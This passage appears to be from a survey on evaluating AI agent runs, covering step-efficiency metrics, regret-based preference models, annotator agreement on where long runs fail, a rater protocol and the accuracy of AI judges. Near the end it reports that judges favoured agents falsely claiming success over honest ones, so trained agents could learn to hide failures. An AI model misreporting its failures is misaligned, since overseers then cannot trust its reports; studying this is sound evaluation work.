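where $r_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\bar t_{\text{fail}}$ is the average length of the failed runs and $S$ is the agent's step limit. The second factor penalises agents for long failures. Suppose an agent solves three of four tasks in exactly the human number of steps, and fails the fourth after 40 of 50 permitted steps. Its success rate is 0.75 and its WES is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so the same division would suggest that it takes five times as many steps as necessary, although its successful runs had none to spare. With a limit of 100 steps and the same behaviour, the result would be 1.7.

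The 16 agents in that study used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) tested five somewhat newer agents and reported ordinary ratios. The agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks, and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. The lower ratios on complex tasks probably don't mean the agents planned better. They completed only 9–19% of those tasks, so if the ratios cover completed tasks, they probably describe the easier ones. The people were also new to the software and succeeded at only 61.2% of the complex tasks, so their step counts are a low standard.

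*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) used 2,910 much shorter tasks, each built around one element of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider. A person did every task twice, and the shorter attempt became the reference. Gemini 3 Flash, a model from 2025, completed 95.2% of the tasks with a harness called Browser-Use, but only 56.1% within the reference number of steps and 85.3% within twice that number.

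The 56.1% is generous because a single Browser-Use step can contain up to four actions, but the test was also strict, since the typical reference was only two steps long and one extra step was enough to exceed it. When the same model worked from a text outline of the page with one action per step, it passed fewer tasks (89.6%) but completed more of them (74.7%) within the human step count. The harness with the higher success rate can therefore be the less efficient one.

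Guan and colleagues also checked how much the choice of person mattered. Two more people did 278 of the tasks, and each of the three averaged about 1.05 times the others' typical number of actions. The agents tested on those tasks took 1.27 to 3.02 times as many actions as the people. So one annotator's habits don't explain the gap, at least for tasks this short. People probably differ far more in how they would approach a 200-step task.

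### What people compare when they choose

Often there is no step count to compare, so someone looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. AI judges can do this too, and developers can train agents on the choices. But to learn from a choice, a developer has to assume something about what the person was comparing.

The usual assumption is *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected during each stretch. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the stretches and $r$ the reward for each step, the probability that the person prefers $\sigma_1$ is

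$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\right), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead. This is the same quantity as in the perfect step score, added up over the stretch:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

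$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\right)$$

When every action has a predictable result, the values in the middle cancel and leave

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_\sigma r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) includes a case where the two models make different predictions. An agent has to reach a goal, and each step gives a reward of −1. In one stretch it takes two steps away from the goal, and in the other it takes two steps towards it. Both stretches have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will be indifferent. If the agent starts $d$ steps from the goal, the best return it can achieve is $-d$. Moving away leaves it $d+2$ steps from the goal, for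 a regret of $-d - (-2 - (d+2)) = 4$. Moving closer gives a regret of $-d - (-2 - (d-2)) = 0$. The regret model predicts that people will choose the second stretch with probability logistic(4), or 98%.

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real choices by teaching people a game in which they steered a delivery van around a grid, with rewards in dollars. After excluding people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. They measured each model's prediction error as a cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Guessing had a loss of 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. Among pairs with the same difference in rewards, people also tended to prefer the stretch that left the van in a better position.

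The regret model fits better, but neither model fits closely. A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model gave a probability of roughly 57% to the choice the person made, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The regret model assumes that people recognise a good decision when they see one, which is more plausible for a van on a small grid than for an agent in unfamiliar software. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise, in which raters consider what may follow a stretch but need to know less about how the environment works. Training can bring people's choices closer to the regret model, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

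The van always went where the player sent it, so the game couldn't show how people deal with luck. Suppose an agent can play safe and earn 0, or gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who compares results will rank the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last, so their ranking can't show which plan was better. Someone who compares decisions will prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even if the gamble lost, and the safe choice when the prize is 9. A feedback form should therefore make clear whether it is asking which result the rater would rather have or which choice they would have made at the time.

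### Starting both runs from the same point

If two stretches begin in the same situation, $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ is the same for both and cancels. If both also continue to the end of the task, $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ is zero because no further reward is possible. The comparison then depends only on the rewards collected, so partial return and regret rank the two stretches the same way, and the rater doesn't have to estimate what the best plan could have achieved. This holds exactly only when actions have predictable results. Otherwise luck can decide which stretch in a single pair scores higher, and the rater needs several runs of each plan.

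Different starting points make the comparison harder. Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a wall. One is speeding towards it and about to crash, while the other has just avoided a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit anything yet. Similarly, an agent that takes over a broken program may look worse than one that is breaking a working program.

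Cutting both records to the same length causes another problem. Under partial return, adding a fixed amount to the reward for every step changes both totals equally, so the comparison comes out the same whether steps are penalized or rewarded. Yet an agent that loses 1 point per step should finish quickly, while one that gains 1 point per step should never finish. Complete runs of different lengths preserve this information.

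*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges that comparing whole runs makes it harder to tell which part of a run made the difference. Where the environment allows it, a good compromise is to restore a run at the point where the two plans diverge and let each plan continue to the end with the same tools and remaining budget.

### Several good solutions, privileged knowledge and extra checks

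Even with a sensible reference, a difference between it and the run isn't always a fault. Many tasks have several good solutions. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) examines 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, and warns that an agent can pass the tests while changing different files from the expert, or different amounts of code. Gupta and colleagues deal with this by comparing the agent's code with a set of verified fixes and using the closest one. With $\phi(x)$ for the changes that the agent has made so far and $\phi(x^*)$ for those in a correct fix, the distance is

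$$D = \min_{x^*}\left(1 - \frac{|\phi(x) \cap \phi(x^*)|}{|\phi(x^*)|}\right)$$

Suppose one fix takes six changes and another takes four, and the agent has made one of the six and three of the four. Its distance from the nearer fix is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. If it then removes two of those three changes, the distance rises to 0.75, and the increase of 0.5 counts as backtracking. The agent may have made a mistake, or it may be switching to the other fix. A feedback form can list the known good solutions and let reviewers choose the one closest to the run or mark the run as a valid approach that isn't listed.

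The reference may also depend on knowledge that the agent lacked. The 2018 recommendation of SPL allowed for this: 0.5 counted as a good score in complex buildings that the robot had never seen, because the reference path comes from a complete map while the robot has to look around. On the form, the rater can name the step at which the agent had enough information to choose the reference plan. If there is no such step, the choice was not a mistake, though failing to look for the information may have been.

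An agent's extra steps may be useful checks. The shortest solution leaves checks out because every step in it is already known to work. But in the website example, one command to display the current folder could have saved GPT-5's run. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), Sahoo and colleagues found that 10.7% of the successful coding runs they examined had a deficient process, such as blind retries or missing verification. So some successful runs are short because the agent skipped a step it should have taken.

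A check is worth making if it is likely enough to prevent a larger loss. One step with a 5% chance of saving 40 later steps saves two steps on average. On the form, the rater can mark each group of extra steps as checking, exploration or repetition, and write what the agent would have done differently if the result had been different. If the answer is "nothing", the steps were probably wasted.

### An unfamiliar plan that is better

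The most serious risk is that the reviewer penalises a better plan because it differs from the human one. This could happen often, because agents work differently from people. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) scored how similar the patterns of clicks and keystrokes were. Sighted users scored 86.2 when compared with each other, and an agent scored 42.8 when compared with them. The lower score does not show that the agent's way was worse.

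If the reference solution for the misspelt company name in 300 documents was made without scripts, the two-step plan of search-and-replace and a spot check would score very low on a measure of similarity. Its SPL would be 1, the same as for an agent that edited every document by hand, because SPL is capped there. WES has no such cap, so the score would reflect the saving. Measures based on an expert's patch can also penalize a good solution for differing from the reference, since a correct fix in a different part of the program gets a low recall.

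Reviewers can reduce this risk by judging the result, the resources used and any side effects before they see the reference. To mark the plan down after that, they should have to name a specific harm on the form, such as wasted steps, a risk to the user's data, a broken instruction or code that will be hard to maintain. "A person wouldn't do it this way" should not be enough. If reviewers still disagree, they can have the same agent try both plans several times from the same starting point. If the unfamiliar plan does better, it should replace the old reference, because a mediocre example can hold back later attempts, as the slow *SuperTux* route did.

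A short, unusual plan still needs a careful check. The search-and-replace command might change the name inside a quotation or alter the similar name of a different company, and a spot check of three documents could easily miss both mistakes.

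## How well people judge the strategy of long runs

Any comparison with a reference solution relies at some point on a person's judgment, for example about whether an extra step was a useful check. How far to trust that judgment depends on what the person is judging. People usually agree on whether a run succeeded. They agree much less on where a long run went wrong, and researchers have hardly measured whether people agree on how good the strategy was.

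### Did the run succeed?

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students judged 931 runs by agents that operate phones. Two to four students judged each run independently, and on average a pair gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time. About half of the runs succeeded, so two people guessing would agree about half the time. Correcting for that chance agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.77.

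Annotators agree about as well on longer runs. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, studied computer-use runs of about 60 steps that often involved several applications. For three of the agents, a second annotator independently labelled 30% of the runs, and kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88. The annotators used a rubric that listed requirements, which probably helped. They also marked the step where each failed run went wrong, but the detailed agreement figures cover only whether the agent completed the whole task.

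Experts' success labels can still be wrong. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), six experts labelled runs by web agents. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert later checked 30 of the runs labelled successful and rejected 8. In one rejected run, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot.

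### Where did it go wrong?

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (August 2026) asked this about much longer runs in *LongRCA Bench*, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps and cover programming, travel planning, web tasks and everyday services. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science annotated the runs. For each run, they named the role responsible, such as the agent in charge of accommodation, and the root step. The root step is the earliest one that introduced an error that contributed to the failure and that no later step repaired.

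The students saw the task, the full record and the result of the official evaluation. They also had AI-written summaries that described what happened in each part of the run without judging the cause. After a practice round on 100 runs, 294 runs in the main round received two or three independent annotations each, which gave 310 pairs of annotations to compare.

| Distance between the two root steps | Practice round | Main round |
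|---|---:|---:|
| Same step | 24.7% | 40.3% |
| 1–5 steps | 13.2% | 10.0% |
| 6–20 steps | 15.5% | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 46.6% | 38.1% |

Annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs, while two people picking steps at random from a run of this length would match less than 1% of the time. But when annotators disagreed, their chosen steps were usually far apart. They blamed the same role in 66.1% of pairs, and in those they chose the same step 59.0% of the time. When they blamed different roles, they chose the same step only 3.8% of the time, and their choices were a median of 42 steps apart. So most of the disagreement seems to be about which error mattered, rather than exactly where it began.

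One travel-planning run of 223 steps shows how this can happen. A search returned prices per night, but at step 73 the accommodation agent recorded the first price as the total for two nights. It made the same mistake with four more properties at steps 74 to 77, and eventually chose the one from step 74. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities but missed the hotel price. The final label is step 73, although an annotator could argue for step 74. Someone who thought the check should have caught the error might choose a much later step, even though the definition rules this out.

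Some runs, such as erosions, may have no root step. Zhang and colleagues had two experts resolve disagreements, and they excluded 60 of the 1,200 runs they reviewed because the cause stayed ambiguous, a label was invalid or the evidence was too weak.

Labels this noisy can still be good enough for comparing tools. Zhang and colleagues rescored six AI methods 10,000 times on the 294 runs, each time using the answer of one randomly chosen annotator per run. The same method was best at finding the exact step in all 10,000 rescorings. But averaging over many runs doesn't help a developer who wants to know what went wrong in one of them.

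Annotators still disagree when they can mark several steps. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, three annotators marked the steps they thought caused a failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by just one annotator.

### Why other studies report higher agreement

Chance agreement in *LongRCA Bench* is tiny because there are so many steps to choose from, so 40.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4. Several other studies report kappas above 0.73.

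Reported agreement figures often come from shorter runs. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 for the earliest decisive error, but according to Zhang and colleagues, its coding runs averaged about 52 steps. Fan and colleagues report 0.767 on even shorter runs. Their annotators also had an easier task, because they labelled every step instead of searching a long record for one cause.

Training probably helps too. Fan and colleagues required annotators to complete a tutorial and pass a test. In *LongRCA Bench*, exact agreement rose by about 16 percentage points after the practice round, with the same annotators and definition. The two rounds used different runs, though, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

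Some studies drop difficult cases. *OSReward* (2026), for example, discards runs with remaining quality problems during annotation instead of forcing a label on them. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but agreement measured after such filtering would overestimate agreement on new, unfiltered runs.

Finally, annotators often check an AI's work instead of starting from nothing. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists reviewed errors that an AI judge had flagged. They decided whether each flag was right, in the right place but badly explained, or wrong. Their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two annotators. The figure comes from 15 runs, and it doesn't show how well people would find errors that the AI missed.

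### When both annotators see the same draft

The kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 that Zhao and colleagues report for programming runs may be partly due to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Both reviewers of each run started from the same AI draft. They would agree often if the drafts were mostly right, but also if they both tended to accept the draft. If each reviewer independently kept the draft label 90% of the time, whatever the record showed, both would keep it in 81% of cases. They would therefore agree at least that often, even if they would never have agreed without the draft.

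*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that trace faults in online services, shows that a high rate of agreement between reviewers can mean little. Two reviewers each checked ready-made annotations of how 500 faults had spread, and each accepted about 97% of them. Their decisions matched 97.4% of the time, but two people who accepted that many at random would match 93.6% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.59.

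People agree with an AI much less when they can't see its answer. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers looked for hallucinations in agent runs without seeing the AI judge's output, and agreed with it about 60–65% of the time. The tasks in these studies differ too much to attribute the whole gap to anchoring. A proper test would have people label the same kind of runs and randomize whether they see a draft, but none of these studies reports one.

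### Finer categories lower agreement

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two people classified 20 sentences describing what agents did. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for 10 broad actions, such as planning or retrieving information, and 0.72 for 46 narrower ones. The sample was small, but agreement was also lower for more specific labels in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, where alpha was 0.72 for which agent caused a failure and 0.64 for which step did.

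Raw percentages can overstate how well people agree. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people checked runs for 17 types of error and agreed on 86.8% of the decisions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47. Those two figures imply that chance would produce about 75% agreement, probably because most error types don't apply to most runs.

Agreement also depends on whether a category describes something visible. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labelled 32 runs by agents that repair software with a visual interface. They agreed in all 32 runs on whether the agent had obtained relevant information from the running program, but in only 15 on whether there was an implementation error or an incomplete repair (kappa 0.24). Many of the disagreements over such labels were between "not observed" and "unknown", so clearer instructions might have prevented some of them.

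This is a problem for a form that asks raters to choose among many kinds of bad strategy. Raters should agree more on questions about visible facts, such as whether the agent looked at the program before changing it, but someone still has to decide what those facts imply about the plan.

### What the labelling costs

Annotators for *Counsel* took about 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 minutes per data-analysis run. At that rate, labelling 1,000 runs twice would take

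$$1{,}000 \times 2 \times \tfrac{20 \text{ to } 30}{60} \approx 670 \text{ to } 1{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

or 19 to 29 weeks for one person working 35 hours a week. This is probably an underestimate for judging strategy, because these annotators only had to check errors that an AI had flagged. The annotations in *LongRCA Bench* typically took 30 to 40 minutes each, which would bring the total to between 1,000 and 1,330 hours. If people disagreed as often as they did there, a third person would have to settle about 600 runs, which adds 300 to 400 hours if each takes as long as an annotation. Pisupati and colleagues also cite an estimate of about two hours per run for software repair, or 4,000 hours in all.

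Annotators could instead label every run once and a random 200 of them a second time. This takes 1,200 readings rather than 2,000 and still gives an estimate of how much annotators disagree.

### Was the strategy good?

Few studies ask people to rate strategy itself. AgentRewardBench comes fairly close. Its experts judged whether each run succeeded, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated a sequence of actions without making progress. Their answers would help identify some wasteful plans, but not an orderly search through 12 modules when a test script would have been better.

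For *TraceGraph* (2026), two annotators read two or three consecutive fragments of a run and judged, among other things, whether a step marked a clear change of strategy or phase. They could not see which model had produced the run or whether it succeeded, and they could answer "unclear". The task tests whether people can recognise a change of strategy, but not whether they can tell if the change was wise.

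*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical decisions. An AI can reach the correct diagnosis after ordering a dangerous test, so three annotators score every decision for validity and potential harm, separately from the diagnosis. Each annotator scores about 410 decisions across 90 runs, so the runs are short, with four or five decisions each on average. Like other step scores, these scores can also miss a poor strategy when each decision looks sensible.

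The best evidence on whether people recognise good decisions comes from small games in which the experimenters can calculate the right answer.

### Teaching raters to judge decisions

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes experiments in which people chose between two short paths in the delivery-van game. The experimenters tried to get people to choose the path with less regret, and compared their choices with those of control groups. The percentages are the share of choices in which people picked the path with less regret.

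| What the experimenters did | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Displayed each path's regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Taught people to work it out | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Taught them, then switched to a different game | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In the first experiment, the screen showed the best possible score from the start, the best score still possible after the path, and the difference between them, called the "opportunity cost". Nobody told the participants to use these figures. The effect was large, but this control group did unusually badly, perhaps because it was asked "Which shows better behavior?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

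The second experiment used more demanding training, in which people learned to add the score so far to the largest increase still possible. They practised on 18 pairs of paths, with feedback on the last 12. The training also covered mistakes to avoid, such as choosing a path only because its score so far was higher. Their judgments moved by less than seven percentage points, though the effect was statistically significant.

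The training did not carry over to a new game about a spaceship. The experimenters suspect fatigue was the reason, because participants who received this training found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned to compare only the rewards collected. With ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

In the last experiment, asking people which path "reflects better decision-making" made no significant difference. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" significantly raised the share of choices that matched the rewards collected, from 54.8% to 65.2%. So it may be easier to get people to judge results than decisions.

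About a quarter of choices did not match the regret even when it was on the screen. The people choosing knew the rules, saw the whole map and compared short paths, so judging the strategy of a 200-step run is presumably harder. Raters of such a run could see the share of successful restarts from several points in the run instead of the regret, but whether this would improve their judgments is untested.

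### A protocol for human raters

Most of the steps below come from these studies or follow from their results. The combination as a whole is untested.

1. Choose at least two raters who could do the task themselves and who know more than one way to do it.

2. Let them practise on runs that won't be in the final set, and discuss every disagreement until they use the terms in the same way. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a second annotator practised on separate material and then worked without seeing earlier labels or AI output.

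3. Give raters the full record and a short factual summary of each part, with step numbers and the budget used so far. The summary should not say what was good or bad. Hide other raters' answers and any verdict by an AI.

4. Hide the outcome at first. The final steps usually reveal it, so cut the record at two or three important choices, such as when the agent commits to an approach or continues after repeated failures. Include some choices from runs that went well, or raters will learn to expect a mistake at every cut.

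5. At each cut, ask the same few questions:
   - What else could the agent have done, and what would you have chosen with the budget that was left?
   - Which facts in the record so far support your answer?
   - If the agent continued from here 100 times, how often would it succeed?
   - Is the approach wasteful, short-sighted, almost hopeless or none of these, and how sure are you?

   The estimate out of 100 is useful because a developer can check it on a few runs by restarting the agent.

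6. Then show the rest of the run and its outcome, and ask where it went wrong. Let raters give a range of steps, name several causes or answer "no single step". They may not change their earlier answers.

7. Calculate agreement before anyone discusses the runs, and only then have raters talk through their differences. If they can't agree, a senior expert should see their labels and reasons but not the AI's verdict, as in the medical study. Keep the original answers, and mark a run as disputed if both views remain reasonable.

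8. If AI drafts are necessary to save time, have people label a random tenth of the runs without them. If agreement is much lower on that tenth, the figure for the other runs mostly measures how often people accept the draft.

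## How well AI judges assess whole runs

Labelling 1,000 runs twice takes one person about half a year, so developers leave most of this work to AI judges. Researchers have tested these judges, like human judges, mainly on identifying whether a run succeeded and where it went wrong, and much less on assessing its strategy.

### Ways to use a judge

An AI judge can score one trajectory at a time. Some judges are reward models that output only a number, and others are general language models that write out reasons before giving a grade. A judge can also compare two trajectories for the same task. This requires no absolute standard, but the judge has twice as much to read and may favour whichever run comes first, so evaluators usually repeat the comparison with the order reversed. Finally, a judge can mark the step where a run went wrong or report that there was no mistake.

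AI judges seem to choose somewhat better when they compare attempts than when they score each one separately. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), a team at the phone maker OPPO had GPT-4.1 attempt each of 165 research questions four times. When a judge saw all the candidates together and picked one, 63.0% of the final answers were right, compared with 59.4% when it scored them separately and 55.8% for a single attempt. The difference between comparing and scoring is only six questions, though comparing also did better with two other search methods.

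### Plan-RewardBench

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, the nearest thing to a test of judging strategy. The judge has to pick the better trajectory in each of 1,171 pairs. Of these, 484 are about planning, and the rest are about recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and handling requests that the available tools cannot help with.

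Wang and colleagues had several models attempt each task, and these ordinary attempts make up about 70% of the trajectories. Another 8% contain faults inserted by rule, such as a dropped constraint or a budget that does not add up. For the remaining 22%, a model made high-scoring runs slightly worse by editing the agent's text but not the tool calls or their results.

Three AI judges then graded every trajectory from 1 to 5. For planning, a 5 requires completing every subtask with the right tools and no redundant calls. One or two redundant calls lower the grade to 4, and inventing a tool's output lowers it to 1. Wang and colleagues paired a high-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one for the same task, and kept the pair only if a separate AI comparison produced the same ranking.

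So the answers counted as correct come from AI judges. Two people also compared 80 of the planning pairs. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, the lowest of the four task families, but this doesn't measure how well they agreed with the AI labels.

The study tested 21 evaluators: six reward models that score each trajectory separately, three reward models trained to compare and explain, and twelve general language models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best average accuracies in the three groups were 69.2%, 66.5% and 70.0% respectively, so no type was clearly ahead. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two general models, Qwen-Plus and GPT-5, and of INF-ORM, the best of the reward models that score trajectories separately.

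| Task type | Pairs | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5 | INF-ORM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planning, single-turn, easy | 144 | 84.6 | 83.9 | 79.9 |
| Planning, single-turn, hard | 158 | 74.7 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| Planning, multi-turn, easy | 109 | 68.4 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| Planning, multi-turn, hard | 73 | 68.8 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| Recovering from errors | 361 | 73.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 55.9 | 84.8 | 58.5 |
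| Unsuitable or missing tools | 275 | 63.7 | 69.7 | 66.9 |

GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but did no better than guessing on the hardest planning tasks, so a good overall score is weak evidence that a judge assesses plans well. Qwen-Plus may have had an advantage because it had also produced some of the trajectories. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A judge with 70% accuracy can still be useful. In a separate test of tool use, Qwen-Plus picked one of four attempts at each task. Its picks scored 55.1, compared with 49.3 for picking at random and 61.5 for always picking the best attempt, so it achieved about half of the possible gain.

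The evidence that judges do worse on longer runs is mixed. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. But no run was longer than about 30,000 tokens, so the longest group must count the tokens of both runs in a pair, and it probably contains few pairs. When runs were grouped by number of turns, general judges scored 60% on the shortest runs, 72% on runs of 16 to 20 turns and 66% on runs of more than 30. Only the separate scoring models fell close to chance on the longest runs, at 52%. The kinds of task also differ with length, and the average run had only about 11 turns, so these results don't show how judges would do on a run of several hundred steps.

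### What the pairs isolate

The two runs in each pair have the same task and tools, as they should in a test of strategy, but many pairs differ in something other than strategy. In pairs where a model edited only the text, the agent took exactly the same actions in both runs. In pairs of ordinary attempts, the runs can differ in many ways at once, and a fabricated result counts for more than a clumsy plan.

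The planning pair printed in the study shows how small the difference between two runs can be. A user asks for the sum of 5, 10 and 15, has the agent use it to solve an equation, and then asks what would change if the total were 50. The rejected run wastes one call by adding the original three numbers again.

The grading rules would also miss the poor plan in the bug example. An agent that reads twelve modules one by one never repeats a call. If it finds the bug in time, it has done every subtask with suitable tools and would get a 5, the same as an agent that wrote the test script. Plan-RewardBench therefore tests whether judges notice faulty execution, including some kinds of waste, more than whether they recognise that another approach would have been better.

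### Frontier judges on Traverse

Rahman and colleagues used Traverse to test how well six frontier models, acting as judges, find the step that people marked as the first mistake in a run. The table gives the percentage of failed runs in which each judge named that exact step. For software, it also gives the percentage in which the judge came within three steps.

| Judge | Software, exact | Software, within three | Terminal, exact | Science, exact |
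|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 32.4 | 22.7 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 24.6 | 39.5 |

No judge found the first mistake in even a third of the software or terminal runs. There were only 38 science runs, and they were much shorter, at about 12 steps. Their annotators could also see suggestions from AI judges, which may have brought the labels closer to such judges' answers. On the longer runs of LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that the best of five existing methods identified the root step 13.2% of the time, while their own method did so 24.1% of the time.

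Some of these errors may come from unclear definitions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined airline customer-service runs in which the agent had left something undone, and the correct label was the late step where it gave up. GPT-4o tended to look for an early cause, and was less accurate than a rule that always picks the last step. In a further test with an open model, stating the definition in the prompt roughly doubled the model's accuracy, but the last-step rule was still more accurate.

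Deciding whether a run failed at all looks easier, but the best scores on Traverse were only slightly higher than a judge would get by calling every run a failure. The best F1, which counts both missed failures and false alarms, was 69.9% for software and 88.2% for terminal tasks. Calling every run a failure would score 67.5% and 85.7%, because so many of the runs had failed.

The judges also erred in opposite directions. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failed runs, but its results imply that it flagged about 55% of correct ones. On terminal tasks, it flagged about 80% of correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of correct software runs but caught 32% of failed ones.

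### Scout, a small judge trained on human labels

Rahman and colleagues then trained their own judge, Scout, from an open model with 4 billion parameters. They first had Gemini 3 Flash write explanations for the human labels, and trained Scout to reproduce the explanations and verdicts for 1,904 runs. In a second stage, Scout wrote its own analyses and received a reward for matching the labels.

Choosing that reward was difficult because most steps are correct. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The average of the two seems fair, but a judge that calls everything correct has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$, and so scores 0.5 without finding anything. Suppose a run has 27 correct steps and 3 incorrect ones:

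| Judge | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Average | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calls everything correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Finds 1 mistake, wrongly flags 9 steps | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Finds 2 mistakes, wrongly flags 3 steps | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the average, a first clumsy attempt to find mistakes earns no more than not trying. The product rewards the attempt, and it is also zero for a judge that calls everything incorrect. For a failed run, the full reward is

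$$r = 0.7 \cdot R_c R_i + 0.3 \cdot v$$

where $v$ is 1 if Scout correctly says that the run contains a mistake, and 0 otherwise. The second term gives Scout something to learn from before it can find any of the mistakes. For a run without mistakes, where $R_i$ is undefined, the step score is 1 if Scout calls every step correct and 0 if it does not.

On 258 runs kept out of training, Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger frontier judges. It also helped choose among several candidate runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the runs it picked succeeded on 90.2% of tasks, compared with 84.3% for runs picked by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. The gain over a single attempt is seven or eight of the 89 tasks. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified (from 75.6% to 78.0%) and on science tasks (from 50.1% to 53.2%), a field absent from Scout's training.

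These results show that a small model can learn to recognise runs that are likely to pass, but not that it can recognise good strategy. A run that finds the bug in the first module by luck also passes, and selecting for success doesn't penalise it. Scout was also trained on labels for individual steps, and every step can be correct in a run with a poor plan.

### Typical errors

**Finding mistakes in successful runs.** Shen and colleagues mixed ten successful runs into the failed ones without telling the judges. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each flagged a mistake in eight of the ten. In a second set of ten, from a weaker agent, they flagged a mistake in every run. The older GPT-5.5 and o3 flagged three or four, but they found nothing wrong in about a quarter of the failed runs.

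A flag on a successful run can be right, because the agent may have made a real mistake and then repaired it. Annotators for Rahman and colleagues found such a mistake in 44% of the solved software runs. But a person who labelled the same ten runs for Shen and colleagues without knowing the outcomes flagged only one. Claude Opus 5.5 worked from the same pages and flagged none. The GPT-6 judges were also very consistent. Astra gave the same answer all three times on 19 of 20 runs, so repeating the question would not have exposed the problem.

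*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared failed runs in which the agent claimed success with failed runs in which it admitted failure. Across 25 combinations of judge and prompt, AI judges rated the honest run as the worse failure in roughly 70–82% of comparisons. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to hide its failures.

Judges can also mistake activity for quality. Wang and colleagues observed judges that rewarded needless tool calls, gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged, and praised an agent for completing a plan after the user had changed the request. The last error is a failure to judge strategy, because the agent took competent steps toward an outdated goal.

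In the study by Shen and colleagues, the judges placed 31% of their labels on code edits, but only 6% of the largest drops in the chance of success occurred at those steps. The judges tended to mark the step where the agent stated a wrong diagnosis in full or acted on it, rather than the earlier step where it adopted the diagnosis. This is a serious weakness when judging plans, because a poor choice of plan may leave no visible trace until much later.

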